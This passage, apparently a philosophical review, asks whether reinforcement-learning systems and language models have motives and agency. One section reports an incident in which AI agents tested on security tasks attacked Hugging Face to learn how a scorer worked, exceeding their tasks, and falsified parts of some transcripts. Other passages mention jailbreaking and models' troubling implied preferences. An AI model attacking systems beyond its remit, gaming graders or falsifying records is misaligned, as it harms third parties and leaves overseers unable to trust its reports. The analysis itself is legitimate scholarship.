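Here a is the action the system takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions it could have taken. π_β(a | s) is the probability that the imagined pursuer would take that action. β sets how reliably the pursuer chooses what is good for U, and at β = 0 it chooses at random. Σ sums over the system's decisions, and E averages over the situations and actions that the system's own behaviour produces.

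Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. For a single choice like this, the pursuer's probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of β times the utility. With β at about 0.69, the two quantities are 2 and 0.5, so the pursuer goes towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 0.8. This is the best match. The score is

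0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, while one that chooses at random with equal probability scores 0.

The measure has some desirable properties. Multiplying every utility by 10 doesn't change the score, so a robot doesn't count as wanting the charger more just because it was trained on larger rewards. A system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Longer tasks allow higher scores, because a long run of well-chosen moves is less likely to be an accident.

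But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest that any behaviour that does worse than chance could get a minus sign. They defend the unsigned version by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be accidental. Even with the sign, the measure can't distinguish between goals that are best achieved by the same moves. A corridor robot that goes right three times scores 3 × 0.69, or about 2.08, for reaching the charger quickly, and the same for reaching the right-hand end quickly. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" would be just as hard to tell apart, and their scores would differ only once someone moved the coin.

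When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a family of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The result depends heavily on which family they choose. If the family includes, for every possible pattern of moves, a utility function that rewards that pattern for its own sake, any perfectly regular behaviour will get the maximum score.

Langosco and colleagues used a related method to check that misgeneralising agents pursue a goal rather than simply break down. In a simple grid, they compared the explanation that an agent was heading for some square with the explanation that it was a "device" following an arbitrary rule. For an agent that went to where its target used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random off it, the probability was 0.07. The researchers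 admit that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

Both methods measure only behaviour. The supervised copy of the corridor robot gets the same score as the original, and so would a gigantic table of moves. Dennett might accept a purely behavioural test. If a motivational state must be something inside a system that guides it, though, a high score is a reason to look for such a state but doesn't establish that one exists.

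### Whether it depends on the frame

Someone has to choose the utility functions, among other things, before any of these tests can begin. Kenton and colleagues say that their results are relative to the variables in the causal model. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues generalise the point. They set out four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, which they consider arbitrary, and that these choices together make up a frame of reference.

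The goal-conditioned robot has a lasting goal only if we count the program that feeds it the goal as part of the agent. Deciding what counts as a goal is harder than drawing that boundary, because any behaviour can be described as pursuing one. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Every behaviour also maximises at least one reward function, the one that always gives 0. Adaptation is no easier to define. A frozen policy adapts if we count every change in its output, but not if we count only changes in the rule that produces the output.

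Even if all this is right, it doesn't follow that whether a robot has a motive is up to us. Once we have said which system we mean and what counts as a goal, we don't get to decide whether that system has one. Similarly, a passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, and she can't change either fact by choosing a different frame of reference.

Experiments also narrow the choice of goals much more than behaviour alone does. Abel and colleagues note that, without intervention, behaviour doesn't determine the reward function. A function that gives 0 for everything is compatible with the agent passing through the wall or stopping at it, so it predicts nothing. The rock's supposed goal has the same defect, since no change in its surroundings would lead it to take a different route to the goal. "Get to the wall" predicted that the agent would stop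 at the permeable wall, but the agent passed through, and no choice of frame changes that result.

Whether to call something a motive remains partly a matter of choice. Two researchers may agree on everything a thermostat does and on how it works, and still disagree about whether that is enough to call its setting a motive. The same could happen with the Sokoban agent's plans. The researchers would have to decide how much flexibility the word requires, and they couldn't settle that by further experiment. But many useful words have unclear boundaries. There is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins, and nobody concludes from this that baldness is a matter of choice.

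Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a proof, and they leave open how to choose between frames. They mention usefulness as one possible guide, which is also Dennett's standard, but what is useful depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to improve the training of CoinRun agents should include the training process in the system, and will find that this larger system responds to coins. Someone about to deploy the trained network should leave the training process out and expect the network to run to the right.

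## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a CoinRun agent, which can only run and jump, a large language model can write that it prefers one outcome to another and give its reasons. This makes it easier to credit the model with motives but harder to test whether it has them, because it learned to write from people who had motives of their own. Reinforcement learning is also only one of two quite different methods companies use to train these models.

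### From prediction to reward

In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text. Semler gives the example "My pet named Muffin is a". A good model assigns a high probability to "dog" as the next word and a low one to "suitcase". The training program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, changes the weights to make that word more probable, and moves on. (Strictly, models predict tokens, which may be only parts of words.)

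In the second stage, the model writes responses and receives rewards for them. Some rewards are based on human ratings. People compare the model's answers, and engineers train another network to predict their ratings and use its predictions as rewards. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training its text predictor GPT-3 on human judgements. Other rewards come from a program that checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether a piece of code works. On longer tasks, the model writes a command, reads the result, and may repeat this for hundreds of steps before it gets any reward.

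The policy here is πθ(y | x), the probability that a model with weights θ writes the response y to the prompt x. The policy-gradient update is

θ becomes θ + α(R − b) ∇ log πθ(y | x)

R is the reward, α is the learning rate, and b is a baseline, often the average reward for several attempts at the same prompt. The last term is the direction of change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. The update therefore makes a response more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. Suppose the model tries a problem four times and only one answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the baseline is their average, 0.25. The reward minus the baseline is 0.75 for the right answer, which becomes more probable, and −0.25 for each wrong answer, which becomes less probable. The corridor robot without stored values learned by the same rule, with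 a single weight h and no baseline.

### Outputs that change later inputs

In 2022, Butlin denied that models trained only to predict text are agents. During pre-training, a model's prediction doesn't affect its next input, which comes from the training text. If the model predicts "suitcase" where the text has "dog", the next input still contains "dog". The model therefore can't learn to choose a word because of what that word makes possible later. This is easy to miss because a deployed model adds each word it writes to its own input, so the skill would be useful there.

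Butlin named two things that such a model lacks: training in which its outputs affect its later inputs, and a way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Reinforcement learning from human ratings seems to supply both, since the model's early words become inputs for its later ones and the rating applies to the whole answer. But this assumes that each word is a separate output. If the whole answer is one output, the model faces something like a bandit problem, in which it receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one reward before moving on to an unrelated prompt. Butlin discusses translation programs that compare several complete sentences before choosing one. He counts the whole sentence as the output and denies that the comparison makes the program an agent.

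Training on long tasks avoids this difficulty. A model that has to fix a bug may run the faulty program before it edits anything. Running the program earns no reward, but the error message becomes part of the model's next input and makes success more likely. If the model succeeds, the update makes it more likely to run the program first in future because doing so led to success, much as Monte Carlo control reinforces a robot's early moves. Companies now routinely train models this way, so Butlin's 2022 reason for denying agency no longer applies to those models.

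Not everything such a model writes is necessarily an action. Reward training may explain why a model runs the program first, while its spelling comes from pre-training. A goal in Butlin's sense is only a standard for judging the system, so we still need to find something inside it that works as a motive.

Reward training may help with another requirement, that a model's internal states be about things in the world. Semler discusses an imaginary octopus, invented by the linguists Bender and Koller, that has never seen anything above water. It taps a cable between two islands, learns the statistics of English, and impersonates one islander to the other. When the other islander is in danger and asks how to make a weapon from the materials around him, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that rewarding a model for true answers gives it a standard outside language,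 because its answers can now fail by misdescribing the world. Semler replies that the standard comes from the training data, which may not match the truth or even what the people collecting the data intended. Her reply is stronger when the reward comes from human ratings than when it comes from testing whether the answer works, because a rater can mistake a broken program for a working one, while running the program usually reveals the fault.

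### Three places for a motive

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the cheapest train to Leeds. It searches several websites and politely declines to use someone else's railcard. A motive might lie in any of three places:

- **The prompt** contains a goal, finding the cheapest train to Leeds.
- **The character** the model is playing, a helpful and honest assistant, has leanings of its own, such as being against fraud.
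- **The weights** hold dispositions left by training, such as a tendency to keep searching when one website fails.

We can change the goal in the prompt, the character the model plays and the model's weights separately. If the user writes "York" instead of "Leeds", the goal changes but the assistant remains as honest as before. If the user gets the model to play a swindler, it may use the railcard while still looking for a train to Leeds. Neither change affects the weights, which only further training changes. The question "What does the model want?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the three it is about, and many disagreements about the motives of language models come from people answering it for different ones.

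### Desires written in English

A written goal may outlast a single conversation in a language agent, such as the party planner in Smallville, so it can affect more of what the agent does. The agent's observations are stored in a file. The language model rates them for importance, draws general conclusions from them and adds a plan for the day to the file. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the agent believes that P if the file contains a sentence stating P, and desires that P if the file contains a sentence such as "You desire that P".

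Their case depends on what these sentences do. Jerry Fodor held that a psychological theory is about beliefs and desires if the states it describes have meanings, have causal powers, and largely fit our everyday generalisations about belief and desire. The party goal has a meaning, helps to cause what the agent does, and combines with the agent's information about the other residents roughly as a person's desire would. It also explains the connection between many conversations that an observer would otherwise find largely unrelated. Some philosophers add that desires direct attention, and the agents consult their goals when deciding which new observations to attend to.

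The party goal also fits the five marks well. It is about a condition that may or may not hold, it works with separate information, and it stays in the file from day to day. Replacing "party" with "chess tournament" would presumably lead the agent to recruit players instead.

If we delete every mention of the party from the agent's files, nothing in the system is directed at a party any more. The language model would still tend to act on whatever goals the files contain, but that tendency is not about parties, so the sentence is the better candidate for the desire. One could object that the sentence is only a reminder, like a note on the fridge saying "buy milk". But the desire for milk is in the person who reads the note, and she still wants milk if we take the note away.

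A person wrote the sentence into the agent's description, so if the agent wants a party, that want is not a result of reinforcement learning. Training by reward may make a model better at pursuing written goals, as it did with the goal-conditioned robot, but someone still has to supply the goals.

### Instability across prompts

Semler objects that beliefs and desires can explain behaviour only if they are fairly stable. A language model may answer very differently when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Users can also get round ChatGPT's safety training with certain instructions ("jailbreaking"), which is hard to reconcile with a firm desire to avoid harm.

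Semler also uses Shanahan and colleagues' comparison of a chatbot to a player in the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and answers questions about it, but a chatbot doesn't commit to one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it names a different object each time, always consistent with its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues therefore describe the chatbot as a simulator that maintains a range of possible characters, and Semler thinks this explains its behaviour better than beliefs and desires would.

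One of the two replies Goldstein and Levinstein have suggested is that each conversation produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. Semler finds it implausible that a prompt could turn something that isn't an agent into one. She adds that beliefs and desires explain little if we have to posit a new set for every conversation.

But a prompt could supply a goal to a system that already has the other abilities it needs, just as entering "cell 4" gave a destination to the goal-conditioned robot, which could already find its way to any cell. Her point about explanation is convincing for a brief exchange, but less so for a task that takes hundreds of steps, where one goal may explain all of them.

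The other reply is that a stable goal underlies the changing behaviour. Semler thinks the most plausible candidate is predicting the next word, and that this is no more a desire than a plant's "goal" of getting sunlight. She compares the model with the actress Lupita Nyong'o, who behaves very differently in *Black Panther* and *Us*. We have evidence, such as her interviews, that Nyong'o has desires of her own apart from her roles, but Semler sees no such evidence for ChatGPT.

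After a model has had extensive training by reward, next-word prediction is a less plausible candidate for its underlying goal. But pre-training still affects its behavior. Semler cites experiments by McCoy and colleagues in which language models decoded a simple cipher better when the hidden message was a common phrase, and sorted words into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. Knowing how engineers built the models helps predict these failures, but attributing desires to the models doesn't.

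### Preferences that hang together

Whether a model has stable preferences is partly a question for experiment, and much of the relevant work came after Semler submitted her thesis in January 2025. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². In their statistical model, the probability of choosing x over y is

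P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability by means of the normal curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

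The researchers also tested whether the models valued some situations as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. The larger models' utilities for the starting situations mostly matched those expected from the endings. The match disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this when asked directly.

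Coherent choices suggest that a model places outcomes on a scale, but not that it will do anything to bring about those at the top. If we asked a well-informed model which of two mountains is higher, its answers would also contain very few cycles, and we could assign each mountain a number that predicted them. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, but these too tested only what the models said they would do. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

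A better test would look for effects on other behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post, reproduces the coherent preferences, including some of the disturbing ones, and proposes using the preferred outcomes as incentives in a competition. Someone who cares more about saving ten lives than about saving one should try harder when ten are at stake, other things being equal. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) raise the related problem that earlier studies usually told models how to act, so a model that favoured one side may simply have been following instructions. They test whether a model's preferences predict its behaviour when nobody has told it to act on them.

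### A vector for preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems and harmful requests. The researchers calculated a utility for each task from these choices, then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the network's activity at the end of each task description. The probe multiplies each number in that activity by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers call the list of weights the preference vector.

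On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of about 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. When the researchers tested the probe on a whole topic they had left out of its training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could predict utilities from the subject matter of a task, without detecting any preference. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a text encoder, a network that represents the content of a text. This second probe predicted the utilities less well. They also took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless counterpart for each, and added responses that complied. Both probes then scored the conversations, once with Gemma acting as its usual assistant and once with Gemma prompted to play an evil character.

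| Average score of harmful minus harmless conversations | Usual assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activity | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

For the evil character, only the probe on Gemma's activity came to favour the harmful conversations. The text encoder's probe did not reverse, which is more informative because that probe does respond to instructions. A prompt to lie reversed its ratings of true and false statements.

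To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers added it to Gemma's activity over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. As they went from strongly suppressing a task to strongly boosting it, the probability that Gemma chose it rose from about 1% to 99%. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

Changing the vector redirects behaviour, so it does well on the test that failed to separate beliefs from desires in the maze. But moving the cheese signal changed where the network "thought" the cheese was, while boosting a task seems to make that same task more attractive, which is closer to what we expect of a motive. Like the corridor robot's learned values, the vector rates the available options and doesn't hold a condition in place until the system meets it. Gilg and colleagues call it an evaluative representation, which seems more accurate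 than "desire".

The preference vector may partly reflect a general judgement of what is good or correct. The probe was trained only on choices between tasks, but it also scores true and false statements differently. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, report that language models represent many kinds of evaluative judgement along one dominant dimension. People can judge an answer correct without wanting anything, so the vector's effect on choices is better evidence of motivation than its ability to predict them.

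### Persona or reward

Butlin, a co-author of the study, cited Gilg's work in his 2026 talk, along with work on emotion concepts by Anthropic, which makes Claude. He noted effects on task choice and error detection, but said that what he was showing appeared to result more from persona modelling than from reinforcement learning.

Persona modelling could produce such a vector without any reward. A model that learns to predict novels, interviews and online arguments has to predict what very different people will choose. A single internal measure of how much the current speaker favours something would help it do this, whatever the speaker's values.

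The results with other characters support this explanation. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the usual assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have predicted them badly. Gilg and colleagues found that the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. Steering with the assistant's vector changed the choices of all six characters they tried. In open conversation, boosting that vector appeared to make the evil character more evil. But 0.24 is a modest correlation, and each probe remained biased towards the character it was trained on, so the characters share only part of the mechanism.

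Mazeika and colleagues also suspect that pre-training data explains why larger models have similar preferences. Reward training would still matter, because it helps make the helpful assistant the model's usual character. Researchers could separate the two influences by looking for the vector in the same model before and after reward training.

If Butlin's remark is right, some of the best evidence for motive-like states in language models concerns states that come mostly from training on prediction, which he thinks cannot make a system an agent. This is a difficulty for an argument that infers motives from reinforcement learning. It doesn't contradict the argument, though, because a system could have evaluative states before it could act on them for the sake of later results.

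One might also say that the vector represents only what a character wants, just as a novelist can know that her villain wants revenge without wanting any herself. But the novelist has other desires, which explain why she is writing the book. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a set of preferences common to all the characters, so the model may have no preferences separate from theirs. During a conversation, the same state reflects what the character favours and helps to determine what the system does, so it may both describe and direct, as the hen's food call does.

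### A motive in an incident report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the automated scorer worked rather than by stealing the answers.

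The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They had found a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. This false belief, together with a goal of passing, would explain why they looked for more information about the scorer. A goal of only producing the answers would not explain this, because they could already produce them.

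The evidence has weaknesses. METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and its data missed a small part of the activity. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, although only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, these removals left out nothing important to its conclusions.

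Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of motive. Semler cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's explanation can leave out features of the prompt that influenced its answer. Agreement between many agents doesn't fully solve this, because copies of one model may all explain themselves in the same misleading way. METR's case is stronger where the messages and reasoning match what the agents did.

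The source of the motive is harder to identify. The prompts don't fully explain it, because the agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the security tasks they had been set. Wanting to pass their own tests doesn't fully explain it either, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Training that rewards success on automatic checks might strengthen a general tendency to find out what a check requires, in which case the motive would be in the weights. The agents might also have been playing a character who refuses to give up. Telling new agents exactly how the scorer works could at least show whether understanding it was a means or an end. If they lost interest in the scorer and went back to trying to pass, understanding it was a means to passing.

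## Motivational states and thick agency

If METR is right that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to understand the scorer, we could explain the attack by a motive, as we explain a burglary. But we also blame a burglar, because we think she could have considered what she was about to do and decided against it. Few people would blame the agents in this way, even if they accepted that the agents had a motive. Similarly, we explain a fox's raid on a henhouse by its hunger without blaming the fox.

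Thick agency is roughly what the burglar has and the fox lacks, but philosophers draw the line in different places. Semler holds that only a being that acts from beliefs, desires and intentions has the kind of agency that matters for morality. Formosa and colleagues attribute basic agency even to a bacterium that adjusts its movements to survive, but reserve autonomous agency for beings that set their own goals and examine their own values. Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, focus on general agency, the ability to act in many different situations, which they think a dog has. Someone who says that AI systems "aren't really agents" could therefore mean any of several things.

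### What a motive might lack

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that people differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. If he then takes the drug, he acts against his own will. Frankfurt called a creature without such higher-order desires a wanton. It may have many desires and be clever about satisfying them, but it doesn't care which of them it acts on. If the corridor robot wants anything, it is a wanton. It goes right because 0.81 is larger than 0.3, and it has no desire about whether those values should determine its action.

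Higher-order states are easy to build, though. We could give the robot with a target register a second register that holds the target it *should* have, and a rule that corrects the first register whenever the two differ. The robot would then have a goal about its own goal. This brings it no closer to being a person, just as a thermostat gains little if a second thermostat turns its dial. The important difference seems to be that the addict can think about whether the drug is worth having.

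Formosa and colleagues describe a different problem for Frankfurt's account. Someone who grew up under oppression may sincerely endorse the desires it gave her, so some philosophers also require freedom from such influences. Formosa and colleagues think that current AI systems resemble people in this position, because training imposes values on them that they can't critically revise.

Michael Bratman's work on planning suggests adding commitment to the account of thick agency. A woman who decides on Monday to go to Leeds on Friday does more than prefer Leeds to the alternatives. She stops weighing up whether to go, turns down an invitation for Friday evening, and starts thinking about trains, although she would reconsider if her mother fell ill. R-Max makes no such commitments, since it discards its plan after every move. The Sokoban agent comes closer because it seems to carry its plans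 from one move to the next, but it is unclear whether it would keep to a plan after finding a slightly better one.

Other philosophers emphasise responsiveness to reasons. In Semler's example, Aleks can walk home by a quick path, where he would injure a bystander, or by a slower one, where he would hurt nobody. To respond to the moral reason here, Aleks has to notice that he would injure someone, treat this as counting against the quick path, and be able to change his route because of it. A planning robot that turns back from a dead charger notices a fact and changes its route, but it is disputed whether the robot treats that fact as *counting against* continuing.

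These requirements can conflict. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he protects him instead. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to the reasons that make protecting Jim right, even though he couldn't state them. If so, Huck responds to reasons but acts against his own assessment of what he should do, so he counts as less of an agent on an account based on self-assessment than on one based on reasons.

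### Five dimensions of agency

One way to deal with these disagreements is to stop looking for a single line. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. A system has this minimally if ascribing goals to it helps to predict, understand or control what it does. It has a high level if it chooses actions by combining separate representations of how good each outcome is and which actions lead to it.
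- Autonomy. A minimally autonomous system can start behaving without anyone prompting it. A highly autonomous one also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- Efficacy. This is the extent to which a system changes the world without someone else's help.
- Planning. This begins with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value and increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
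- Intentionality. This is the ability to act for reasons. A system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons *as* reasons, and then endorse or revise them.

Goal-directedness is the most basic of the five. A robot that moved entirely at random might start by itself and knock things over, but its autonomy and efficacy would serve no aims. Dung treats the other four as independent of each other, and none of the five requires consciousness by definition.

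Butlin thinks that systems that search a model act for reasons, but Dung thinks they show only a high level of goal-directedness. In Dung's view, reasons must belong to the system as a whole. Otherwise, the calculations in a person's brain that guide her hand towards a cup would count as her reasons, although she can neither reflect on them nor experience them. Dung leaves open whether reasons could belong to a whole system without such reflection.

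The table below applies the five dimensions to four cases. The corridor robot is the frozen one with stored values, and the language agent is a model with tools, trained by reward on long computer tasks. The entries in italics are judgements, and the others follow fairly directly from Dung's definitions and examples.

| Dimension | Corridor robot | AlphaZero | Language agent | Human adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
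| Goal-directedness | Minimal | *High, in board games* | *High, on tasks people give it* | High |
| Autonomy | Minimal | Minimal | *Minimal, once someone starts it* | High |
| Efficacy | High | Low | *Low to high, depending on its tools* | High |
| Planning | Minimal | *High, within a game* | *Moderate* | High |
| Intentionality | *None* | *None* | *Unclear* | High |

By definition, the corridor robot has high efficacy, absurd as that looks, because it reaches a real charger without help, while AlphaZero only changes a virtual board. Dung says one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, neither the robot nor AlphaZero has more agency than the other. The human adult has more than both, unless she has locked-in syndrome and can communicate only with her eyes, in which case Dung would rate her low on efficacy.

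Intentionality is the hardest property to assess in the language agent. Such an agent can write down considerations for and against a plan and then change the plan, as we would expect of something that reflects on its reasons. But a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its behaviour. We would therefore need to know whether the written assessment affects what the agent does. One way to test this is to alter the assessment and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly.

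Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a different list of seven capacities, including forming expectations and learning from mistakes. They say that even a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle, has some claim to be an agent. They count self-reflection and self-regulation by norms among the further capacities that make agency more sophisticated.

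Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, calls a description of this kind an agential profile. He uses eight dimensions to assess a network that learned by RL to recommend videos, with viewing time as its reward. He roughly estimates that the network is high on pursuing its goal and on having parts that work together, but very low on reflecting on its goals and on having a body. Crook thinks this combination is risky because people recognise other agents partly by their bodies and self-propelled movement. Someone watching one video after another may therefore not notice that a system is working against her plans for the evening.

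The profiles make it easier to say exactly how two systems differ, but they depend on which dimensions an author includes. Crook, unlike Dung, gives embodiment its own dimension. The profiles also don't determine how much of each property thick agency requires. Someone who thinks only reflection matters will ignore four of the five rows in the table.

### Narrow desires and broad ones

AlphaZero plays chess better than any human but does nothing outside its board games. According to Jebari and Lundborg, this is because its desires are not *productive*. A productive desire can direct behaviour in many situations, usually by combining with beliefs to produce more specific desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that notices some salad comes to want it. AlphaZero's desire to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position produces only desires about chess moves. If AlphaZero had the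 broader desire to win chess matches, and suitable beliefs, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

They argue that a machine like this could not turn itself into a general agent:

1. An agent is general to the extent that its desires are productive.
2. The world can confirm or refute a belief, but not a desire. An agent can therefore get new desires only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
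3. A desire cannot produce another desire that is more productive than itself.
4. So a machine with only narrow desires cannot become a general agent by itself, however intelligent it becomes.

They compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. Improving the map makes it easier to reach a destination but doesn't supply one.

Language agents can now write software, book travel and analyse data, but this versatility doesn't refute the argument, because it comes from text and tasks that people supplied. Chai and Railton observe that AI agents mostly choose only their plans and sub-goals, while their operators set the final goals. The text, tasks and final goals all count as outside influence.

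Language agents raise a doubt about step 1. Finding the cheapest train to Leeds is a fairly narrow goal, and the next user may give the same system a different narrow goal. The system might be general because it has broad abilities and receives many narrow goals, without having any broad desire. Jebari and Lundborg could reply that it has a broad desire to do what users ask. Such a desire would explain nothing about the goal-conditioned robot, which pursues every goal it receives. It is more plausible in a chatbot that looks for the train but declines to use someone else's railcard, since something has to explain why the chatbot follows some instructions and not others.

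Step 2 is more doubtful, because reinforcement learning lets the world change what a system pursues. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, a forum post, points out that if every desire had to come from an earlier one, an AI could never acquire its first. A network that learns to play StarCraft starts with no desire to win, and training gives it one by changing its weights. Jebari and Lundborg might count the training program as an outside influence. The post answers that we could equally count it as part of the agent, and that the choice doesn't matter.

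CoinRun suggests how a narrow aim could become broader. Adding a few levels with coins in random places made training much less likely to produce an agent that just ran right. The aim of reaching a coin wherever it lies can direct behaviour in more situations than the aim of running right. The researchers moved the coins in that experiment, but an agent that kept learning after deployment might come across such levels by itself, and its aim could then become more productive. The agent that ran past the coin gives us little reason to think it wanted reward all along, though Jebari and Lundborg could say that it did and that this desire was already broad.

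It is also hard to tell how productive a desire is before the system has had a chance to act on it. AlphaZero has no information about people and can only make moves, so its failure to recruit opponents doesn't show that its desire is narrow. In the Hugging Face incident, passing a security test looked like a limited goal, yet it seems to have led the agents to attack a company. A commenter on the forum post complains that Jebari and Lundborg offer no way to identify dangerously general agents except by trying them.

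### Doing wrong and being responsible

Even a general agent might not be one we could blame. Semler distinguishes between agents that can act wrongly and agents that we can hold responsible. If a child, Suzie, punches a classmate, she does something wrong but isn't responsible for it in the way an adult would be. Lennie in *Of Mice and Men* kills animals and later a person without meaning to. He has some idea that he has done wrong, but his cognitive impairment makes it inappropriate to hold him fully responsible. By contrast, when someone slips on an icy pavement, the ice causes harm without doing anything wrong.

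According to Semler, an agent can act wrongly only if it can act intentionally and has moral concepts. A lion acts when it kills a gazelle, but it doesn't act wrongly, because it has no concept of wrongness. To be responsible, an agent must also respond to moral reasons and understand why its action matters morally. Semler suggests that a psychopath might know which actions are wrong but fail to see this as a reason to avoid them, although she notes that the evidence about actual psychopaths is mixed.

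A motivational state is therefore only a small part of what either kind of moral agency requires. Even if the corridor robot wants to reach its charger, it has no moral concepts. Semler also denies that current AI systems have mental states, so on her view the agents that attacked Hugging Face did nothing wrong, although the people who set up the tests might have acted wrongly. She compares such cases to a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security. If the giraffe takes the money, it has not stolen anything, but the manager has acted wrongly. A future system that could act wrongly without being responsible would create a harder problem, because there might be nobody responsible for the wrong it committed.

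Semler argues that neither kind of moral agency requires consciousness. For each ability that moral agency requires, she asks whether an agent could have it without feeling anything. For instance, an agent that had never felt pain could still know that others want to avoid it, that causing it is bad and how it changes people's behaviour. She thinks this would be enough for the agent to know its obligations. Similarly, understanding why an action is wrong involves following explanations, giving them in one's own words and applying them to new cases, and none of these obviously requires feeling.

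Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that people sometimes make moral decisions without feeling this pull, and that feelings can lead them astray. Her reply is more convincing on whether an agent without feelings can act wrongly than on whether it can be responsible. Much of the point of blaming people is for them to feel guilty, and such an agent couldn't. Semler accepts that some forms of praise would be out of place for it because it couldn't enjoy them. A critic might say the same about most forms of blame and punishment.

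Sripada gives a different reason for doubting that RL systems can be responsible. Suppose an agent's reward function assigns 10 to cheese and 0 to grapes. The agent may choose the grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to the cheese. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will always choose the cheese. Now suppose the reward function favours bad actions over good ones. The agent can then choose a good action only through ignorance or error. It can't learn to prefer good actions either, because the reward function determines what counts as improvement. Sripada concludes that the agent isn't responsible for the bad things it does.

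He considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. Adding randomness would only make the agent unpredictable. Engineers could add a second reward function that selects the first, but the second would be fixed in the same way. They could also reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires, and let it work out what that is. But an agent rewarded for doing whatever serves its selfish interests could work out what morality requires and still have no motive to do it.

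Another reply compares the agent to people who start with different beliefs but converge on the truth as they get more evidence. Sripada answers that beliefs correspond to the agent's learned values, which do change with experience. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge beliefs, and evidence doesn't change that standard.

If Sripada is right, no artificial agent with an RL architecture is truly responsible for what it does. The same is true of people if they are RL agents, which he calls an open empirical question. Unlike Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, Sripada's argument doesn't assume determinism. It also doesn't rely on Galen Strawson's claim that to be responsible for an action, one must be responsible for the desires behind it.

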